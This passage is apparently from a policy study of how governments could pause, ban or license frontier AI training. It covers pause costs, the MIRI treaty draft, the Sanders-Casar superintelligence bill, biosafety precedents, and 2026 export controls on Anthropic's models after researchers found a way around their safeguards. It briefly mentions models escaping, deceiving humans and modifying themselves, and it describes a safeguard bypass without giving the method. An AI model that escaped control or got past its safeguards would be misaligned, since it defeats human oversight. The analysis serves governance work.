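After one crash, the FAA had a credible estimate that the design would cause another, but it could not be certain. An AI authority will face the same choice after a model's first escape. It should decide in advance what evidence is enough for a temporary order, because waiting for proof that two incidents share a cause means waiting for a second incident. However, the FAA could study recorded flights and thousands of hours of experience with nearly identical aircraft, advantages that an AI authority would lack.

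### The cost of pausing wrongly or too late

Suppose the Secretary pauses the example run for 45 days and the alarm turns out to be false. The estimate below assumes the developer can't use the chips for other work and saved a checkpoint in the hour before the pause.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $4.8 million a day | $216 million |
| Lost computation | One hour of work | $0.2 million |
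| Idle staff | 200 people who each cost $600,000 a year | $15 million |
| Delayed sales | $5 million a day in lost profit | $225 million |
| Total | | About $456 million |

The mistaken pause costs slightly more than the whole run. The sales figure is the least certain, and without it the cost is about $231 million. The developer would lose less if it could rent out the idle chips, but it could lose much more if its investors withdrew or a rival took its customers.

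People other than the developer bear most of the cost of a late pause. An order that costs $456 million and prevents a $1 billion accident is worthwhile only if the accident had at least a 46% chance of happening without it. For a $100 billion disaster, a chance of about one in 220 is enough. A 45-day halt is therefore usually too expensive a response to an ordinary break-in, which supports the catastrophic threshold in section 8.

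How long a mistaken pause lasts also matters. Suppose an authority receives ten warnings about runs like the example, and only one is real. If it pauses all ten for 45 days, the nine mistakes cost $4.1 billion. If a week of testing clears eight of the nine, the mistakes cost about $1 billion. An authority that can test a model within days can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than one that needs six weeks. Section 8 sets deadlines for the Secretary's decisions, but it should also require testing to start at once.

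Nobody can recover every copy of stolen weights, but money can repair much of the harm from a wrongful pause. There is therefore good reason to allow a short pause before the evidence is complete and to compensate the developer if the order was unjustified. Section 8 provides no compensation. Having to repay up to $216 million in rent might make officials too reluctant to act, so Congress should pay from a general fund instead of the department's budget. The developer should be paid only if the evidence was inadequate when the Secretary issued the order, not merely because the danger later proved smaller than it looked.

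## Moratoria and bans that apply to every developer

An order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would stop one developer and leave its rivals free to train. A moratorium or ban bars everyone from an activity, whether or not they have done anything wrong. A developer would still pay for idle chips, but its domestic rivals couldn't use the time to overtake it.

### How a general halt ends

A moratorium with an end date lapses unless its supporters win another vote to extend it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No government imposed such a pause.

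A conditional moratorium lasts until its condition is met, so anyone who can block the condition can prolong the moratorium. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt data centre construction until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from AI. If it passed, 41 senators could keep the halt in place by filibustering every such law.

A permanent ban needs no renewal, but it often has exemptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member state hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Taking good safety precautions is not enough to qualify for an exemption, as is also the case under a German repressive prohibition.

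### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted a detailed treaty for a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Under the 2025 draft, a new inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would apply rules that vary with the size of the training run.

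| Activity | Rule | When the example's chips reach the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free | |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored | After 4 minutes |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | After 7 hours |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | After 42 minutes |

The monitored tier is a licence with deemed approval under the four questions that separate the legal positions. A developer would have to report the run beforehand and hand over its training code, and the CTB could refuse the run if it did not get enough access to the data. If the CTB did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved, although the CTB could extend that period. It could also order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities.

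The CTB could exempt fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

The draft gives a different reason for each threshold. The ban starts slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit on further training addresses models that developers released before the agreement. The agreement could not stop people from using published weights, but the chips needed for a large modification are easier to control. The CTB would use the monitored tier to track how AI development was changing and adjust the thresholds.

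The lowest threshold also fits the draft's hardware rules, which would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost two years to reach 10^24, so a group that stayed below the hardware limit would find it hard to carry out a prohibited run in secret.

The example run uses 310 times the prohibited amount, and a model of that size would not obviously qualify for an exception, so the developer could not start the run. If the agreement took effect on day 40 of the run, the developer would have to stop. Even if it could treat the checkpoint as an older model, it could train for only 42 more minutes.

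A ban at this level would weaken as algorithms improved unless it was updated. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP about 14 months after that model's training. The draft would therefore let the CTB adjust the thresholds and would prohibit some research on more efficient training. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the compute limit, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but could easily miss an algorithm written in a notebook.

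### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September. The bill combines a permanent ban, a conditional moratorium and a licensing system that would follow the moratorium.

The permanent ban covers developing and deploying artificial superintelligence. According to a press release republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system would qualify if it exceeded human cognitive performance across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Sanders and Casar's first summary was broader, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of domains, or that someone could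 easily modify to do so. Under that wording, prosecutors could have argued that chatbots already on sale were superintelligent.

The moratorium has a much clearer boundary, since it covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The developer in the example would reach 10^25 operations on the third day. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. A company could keep selling a model it had already released, but on a literal reading it could not fine-tune that model to correct a dangerous fault. The bill should allow such repairs.

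*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Full staffing is a poor condition because a President could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it by filling them with unqualified people. A deadline for the rules and a minimum number of specialists able to review applications would be better.

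After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore replace a pause on all developers with case-by-case decisions.

A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

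They argue in part that companies have already accepted the principle of stopping. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying they would halt or pause development if they could not make it safe. A statute would take that decision away from the companies. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

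The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to put the bills at the top of their agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

### Recognising superintelligence in a training plan

To apply the permanent ban before a training run begins, officials would have to forecast what the run will produce, because an untrained model does not meet any definition of superintelligence.

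Suppose the department listed 100 kinds of intellectual work and counted a system as superintelligent if it outperformed human experts in more than 50. The developer's previous model outperformed them in 40. The new training run uses ten times as much computation, and earlier tenfold increases added between 5 and 20 kinds of work. The new model could therefore outperform experts in 45 to 60 kinds, and officials could not prove before training whether it would count as superintelligent. The classification would also change if officials compared the model with average adults or with the best person in each field.

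A model's ability to overthrow a government is even harder to forecast, because no earlier model has done it and nobody can safely run the full test. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, ControlAI praised this part of the definition because it identifies the danger without specifying how such a system would work. That helps a law stay current as methods change, but an engineer who faces 20 years in prison also needs to know before starting work whether it is legal.

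The word "recklessly" in a ban could further discourage developers from forecasting what their training runs will produce. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If an employee predicted a 20% chance of superintelligence in a memo, the memo would be good evidence of that, so managers might tell their staff to stop forecasting. The law should require a forecast before every large run and punish developers that hide or falsify one.

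The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which officials could look for in earlier models and in checkpoints. They include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, changing the system's own functions, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Casar described the bill as targeting recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

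Accounts differ on what would happen if a system had such a trait. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that display these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the traits are grounds for a ban, the law could cover products already in use, an objection raised in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The sponsors' press release supports this objection by stating that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research. Caleb Max, who heads a business-friendly AI association, also warned that some executives could claim to have passed the bill's threshold already, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

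Whether a developer could start a run would therefore depend almost entirely on the threshold of 10^25 operations. The permanent ban would matter later, when tests at a checkpoint could give officials grounds to stop the run or destroy the model.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that the new bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists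 had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them.

Almost all scientists appear to have observed the request. About 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. They continued to advise against some experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

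When the scientists ended the pause, they had agreed on how to match precautions to risks but had not proved that the technique was safe. A biologist could tell before an experiment which genes and organisms it would use. The halt was also short and cheap, whereas seven months of idle chips would cost the developer in the example about $1 billion.

### The virus funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. The government asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily, and privately funded research remained legal.

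Like the superintelligence ban, this rule depended on a forecast of the result. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. A rule based on expected results therefore required many individual decisions, even for a small group of projects whose plans the funder had already read.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects before funding them, which made permission a condition of public funding. Few projects went through the review in the following years, and critics said its scope was too narrow and its decisions too secret. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for some dangerous virus research.

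Withholding grants worked because the researchers depended on government money. An AI moratorium needs a statute with penalties and inspections, because withholding grants would not stop a company that pays for its own $432 million training run.

### Why licensing might not be enough

The case for a general halt begins by doubting licensing's weakest premise, that officials can recognise dangerous training runs in advance. If they can't, an agency must either refuse every application or approve runs it doesn't understand. Supporters of a halt conclude that lawmakers should openly forbid frontier training until someone can tell which runs are dangerous. A halt that binds every developer also removes each one's fear that a rival will train the model it has given up.

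However, officials can judge how well a run is contained, and they have experience with runs of familiar sizes. Dozens of models have probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that this record is weak evidence about a much more capable model, whose first serious failure might be irreversible. The argument for a halt is therefore much stronger for runs far larger than any that developers have tested than for another run at 10^25 FLOP. A moratorium that covered only runs more than three times larger than any tested model would address that risk and leave other runs to permits or licences.

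Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agrees that Congress needs to act quickly but argues that the Sanders-Casar bill ignores other ways to prevent harm, such as independent verification organisations. Verification can expose a developer that neglects its precautions, but it doesn't help if nobody knows which precautions would be enough.

### Rivals abroad and lost benefits

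A national halt doesn't bind foreign developers. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If American developers were a year ahead, a six-month halt would use up half their lead, and an open-ended one could eliminate it.

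Supporters can answer that the lead doesn't protect anyone if the leading company can't control its model or guard the weights. That is persuasive for a short halt in which developers improve security. For a halt of several years, the United States would need something like the MIRI draft, with China as a member and inspectors in both countries. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

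A halt would also delay useful models. Casar replies that the bill would not stop all AI, and he expects the technology to bring medical breakthroughs. Existing models would still be available, as would new ones below the threshold. But if the example model would have helped find treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, a one-year halt would lead to 10,000 more deaths. A halt that reduced the risk of human extinction by one in 800,000 would save the same number of lives on average, counting only people now alive. This comparison can't settle the argument, because nobody can measure so small a change in that risk, and delay could even increase it if less careful developers took the lead.

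### Agreeing on when to stop the halt

Under the MIRI draft, the halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, but experts disagree about what evidence would show that it could. No existing test could confirm that superintelligence would be safe, so a halt with that condition might become a permanent ban without any legislature voting for one.

Ending a long halt all at once could be dangerous too. If companies doubled their stock of chips every year during a two-year halt, the developer in the example could return with 400,000 chips and train with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency also kept doubling every nine months, that run would be equivalent to about 25 of its original runs. The authority should raise the permitted amount in steps, perhaps threefold at a time, and have developers test the models from each step before it allows the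 next.

A 12-month moratorium could give the authority time to hire specialists, inspect data centres and write the rules for the first step. If the rules were not ready by then, the legislature would have to vote for an extension and explain what still needed doing.

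## Export controls and informal approval used in place of a licensing law

In the United States, a compulsory AI licence, a dedicated pause order or a moratorium would each need a new statute. Yet in June 2026 the federal government used export law to take one company's two newest models off the market for 18 days, and it delayed another company's release with a request. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official approval although no law requires them to.

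### Three laws written for other purposes

Bullock and colleagues ranked three existing laws among the most promising for federal oversight of frontier models.

| Law | What the government can demand | Does it reach training inside the United States? | Does it reach release or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | A licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or reveals technology to a foreign person at home | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Yes for sending weights abroad; disputed for online use |
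| Defense Production Act | Information, and priority for defence orders | Yes for information; untested as a way to stop a run | Test results, but hardly a ban on release |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An end to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat | Hardly, if the developer, staff and money are American | Possibly, for foreign customers |

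The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export regulations. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items and also restricts exports for certain uses, such as weapons programmes. Under the "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. Software that anyone may obtain and pass on is generally exempt, so the regulations mostly do not cover a model once its developer has published the weights.

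Suppose 60 of the example developer's 200 staff are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If BIS controlled the weights, those 60 would need licences to handle the weights, which could badly disrupt the training run. But the other 140 could continue the run, and BIS could not use the deemed export rule to stop them.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, reaches further into domestic training. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used it to make developers report large training runs and how they secured their model weights. The Act also lets the government put its own defence contracts ahead of private ones. On day 40 of the example run, officials could in theory place a priority order for half of the 100,000 chips. The remaining 50 days of training would take 100 days, and the government would have to pay about $2.4 million a day for the chips it took, at the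 example's rental rate.

Bullock and colleagues describe a more aggressive option, in which the government allocates scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements. They thought this unlikely, since no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies, which rival developers could use to pause together with protection from antitrust suits. According to the same memorandum, Congress last renewed the Act in 2019. That term ended in September 2025, so any use now depends on a later renewal.

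The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis for most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury might try to cut off foreign users of a model. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Act also gives the government very little power over an American company training a model in the United States.

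### The executive order of 2 June

Before Trump signed his order on frontier models, some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much milder. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well a model can attack computers. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered and let the government examine it.

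The government can examine the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public could wait longer. If the examination took the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks before its public release, ordinary customers would get it 44 days after the government did.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts what officials may do under that section, while section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those existing powers.

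### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

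At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

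The two sides disagree about why this happened. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, the method exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

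Anthropic later tested the method on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and its tests don't show what a more skilful user might have got out of Fable with the same method. But they do weaken the case for restricting only Anthropic's models based on the earlier report.

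On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models by the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

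Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organisations. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests than before.

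The withdrawal of the licence requirement had conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### Whether using a model is an export

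Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

Export controls are legally difficult to apply to Fable because when a customer asks it a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly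 cover remote access.

Commerce could respond that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, so access amounts to a transfer. The Harvard analysis counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule exempts that version. Commerce could instead argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that explain how to build a cyber weapon. That would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on every foreign user's requests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

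The rule Commerce cited is also a poor fit. It concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Controlling the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, not ordinary customers.

A court could therefore have found the order unlawful, and one user of the models sued on 23 June. Anthropic still complied with the order within hours. The threat of criminal penalties can lead a company to obey an order well before a court decides whether it is valid.

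### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but launched them to a small group after showing them to the government and being asked to limit the release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI selected the group by submitting customers' names to the government, which gave feedback.

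OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents this as a short-term step and objects to such a process becoming the "long-term default". The company said it agreed because this was the strongest path to wider availability. That is the reasoning of a company seeking permission, since one that felt free to ignore the request could already have released the model widely. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

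### The August framework and the White House Accord

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The June order outlines the framework, but outsiders don't know what score makes a model "covered", how officials choose trusted partners, or what happens if the government objects to a release. A new company can't read the framework before deciding whether to take part.

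On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

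On these terms, the Accord does not require anyone to wait for approval. It could still affect approval in practice if officials began to expect a clean audit before clearing a release. The pending American AI Security Act would make waiting for approval a legal requirement.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* acknowledges that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. It says OpenAI saw what had happened to Anthropic and understood that a request from the same government was not really optional. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, also describes an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one.

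The administration describes its actions differently. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic rested on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the voluntary framework as the way forward. But when a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the framework.

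The four questions that separate licensed from free activity give different results for the two releases.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 to 30 June | GPT-5.6, from 26 June to 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company begin without telling anyone? | No, if any user was a foreign person | In law, yes; in practice OpenAI showed the government the models first |
| Did it have to wait for an answer? | Yes | In law, no; in practice it waited 12 days |
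| Who had the burden of proof? | Anthropic, which had to satisfy Commerce | Nobody in law; in practice OpenAI had to satisfy officials |
| What did the authority have to show to stop the activity? | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, under the rule it cited | Nothing, because it only made a request |

Anthropic faced a real licence requirement, though its legal basis was doubtful. The requirement applied to a single company and began after the models were on sale, so it worked much like a pause order that lasts until the authority is satisfied. GPT-5.6 is the clearer example of de facto licensing, because no law stopped OpenAI from launching it on 26 June, but the company waited for officials to agree.

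Two releases in one month are limited evidence of a permanent system, and OpenAI accepted the limits partly because the framework did not exist yet. Kessler's answer is stronger evidence, because a careful company will treat a voluntary programme as compulsory when an official names the penalty for staying out.

None of this amounted to licensing training. The developer in the example would have dealt with the informal system only when it wanted to release the model. The order invites developers to ask about models "under development", so officials could start making requests earlier, but the known cases concern customers' access.

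### What a statutory licence would add

The developer in the example could plan for a 30-day review with a fixed deadline. At the $5 million a day in lost profit assumed earlier for a delayed launch, it would lose at most $150 million. The informal waits in 2026 were shorter. At the same rate, the 18-day wait would have cost $90 million and the 12-day wait $60 million. But neither company knew at the start how long it would wait, and nothing obliged officials to decide by any date. The regulations do set a deadline for ordinary export licence applications, which must be decided or referred to the President within 90 days. That procedure suits a shipment to a known buyer far better than a service with hundreds of millions of users.

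Published criteria would have helped Anthropic before the launch. Its model had been through government testing and still lost its market three days after release, so cooperation gave it no assurance. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around a safeguard is enough to recall a model, no company could release anything. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging such methods by:

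- how much they add to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack they allow
- how easily someone can turn them into an attack
- how easily someone can find them

A regulator could publish a scale like this without publishing any method. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure.

A duty to give reasons would have exposed the gap between Commerce's legal argument and its real concern. The letter cited military intelligence and did not mention cyber security, but officials' public explanations were largely about cyber security. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. It could hardly fix the alleged fault, or dispute that it existed, without knowing what it was.

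The government's record is weakest on equal treatment. Officials imposed no similar controls on the other American models that could reproduce the results. A possible reason is that a method that unlocks a little of a very capable model may be the first step towards unlocking the rest. But officials did not explain this, and the Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so many people suspected a grudge. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election and secretly excluding the other's. It has no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the government could tell if it had.

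A company that is refused a statutory licence can normally appeal. Lutnick's June letters offered no hearing, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that Act's rules on withdrawing licences and on court review. OpenAI did not even have a formal government decision to appeal. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would end the use of export controls and informal approval for catastrophic risks by making its own procedure the only one.

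### The case for speed and secrecy

Supporters of the June letter can reply that the government did not have time for public rules and hearings. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the export lawyer's argument that if a flaw may give foreigners dangerous abilities, officials should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Public consultation on a new export rule can last months, but an attacker who learns of the flaw can use it the same evening. Publishing the details would also teach people how to repeat the method, and publishing the NSA's tests would let developers train models to pass them.

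The need for speed justifies acting on 12 June better than it justifies what followed. Once the models were off, the immediate danger had passed, and Commerce could have sent Anthropic its evidence and a list of conditions within a few days. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep an attack method from the public, but a poor reason to keep it from the company that has to block it or from a judge who can read classified evidence in private.

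Kessler also told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review saves time on the first day, but the departments could have done it during the 18 days that followed.

Export controls can also stop a dangerous ability from spreading through some models but not others. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a numbered machine. That claim is right about models whose weights anyone can download, but too strong for a model that runs on its owner's servers, since Anthropic could switch Fable off by midnight. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same flaws, and it stayed available throughout.

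## Who may exercise these powers, and what limits them

No judge reviewed the Commerce Secretary's June letter to Anthropic before it took effect, and Congress had never voted on such a power. A statute on frontier AI could divide decisions about pausing, licensing or permitting training among officials, courts and the legislature. Constitutional law would limit all of them, but several constitutional questions about training runs remain open.

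### Matching the decision-maker to the length of the halt

A mistaken pause costs the developer more every day. The government's excuse for acting on incomplete evidence also weakens, because officials have had more time to test the model. A law could therefore let a junior official act immediately for a short time, and require someone more senior or more independent to approve anything longer. For the example run, the division might look like this:

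| Decision | Who makes it | Longest duration | Idle rent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant a routine licence or agree at a hold point | Licensing officials | The licence's term | None, if they decide on time | A tribunal, on appeal |
| Cut the model off from the internet | An official on duty | 3 days | None, if text prediction continues | The agency head |
| Pause the run | The agency head | 45 days | $216 million | A judge, within 14 days |
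| Extend the pause | A minister or the President | 90 days at a time | $432 million per period | A judge, before the extension starts |
| Halt all large runs | The legislature | Set by statute | Depends on the number of runs | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds |

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first, but the regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

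General bans belong with the legislature because they bind developers who have done nothing wrong and have no individual facts to dispute. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings when Colorado raised all their valuations by 40%. The Court reasoned that the owners were protected by their power over the people who made the rule. That protection is weak when an unelected official imposes a moratorium.

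A President or minister answers to voters and can weigh a pause against foreign policy, but may also want to reward friends or punish critics. The FRONTIER Act omits this tier, so the Commerce Secretary would both issue and renew orders. Congress would receive each order and a six-monthly report on how the power was used, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider an override as well. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. An override of a pause that the President supported would therefore usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could avoid this by making every pause expire after, say, 180 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. But 41 senators could then end the pause on a dangerous model by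 filibustering the extension, so a judge is the better choice for extending an order against one developer.

### Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy, the NSA and the European Commission

| Body | Power | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Pause orders under the FRONTIER Act | It tests models and administers export controls | It also promotes American business |
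| Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act | It already responds to attacks on networks | It has less experience of testing models |
| Department of Energy | Compulsory testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Its laboratories have supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts | Its laboratories also work with AI companies |
| National Security Agency | Review before release under the American AI Security Act | It knows how to attack and defend computers | It works in secret and belongs to the Defense Department, a large customer |
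| European Commission | Restrictions under Article 93 of the EU AI Act | It can act for all 27 member states and has a scientific panel | It has no emergency procedure |

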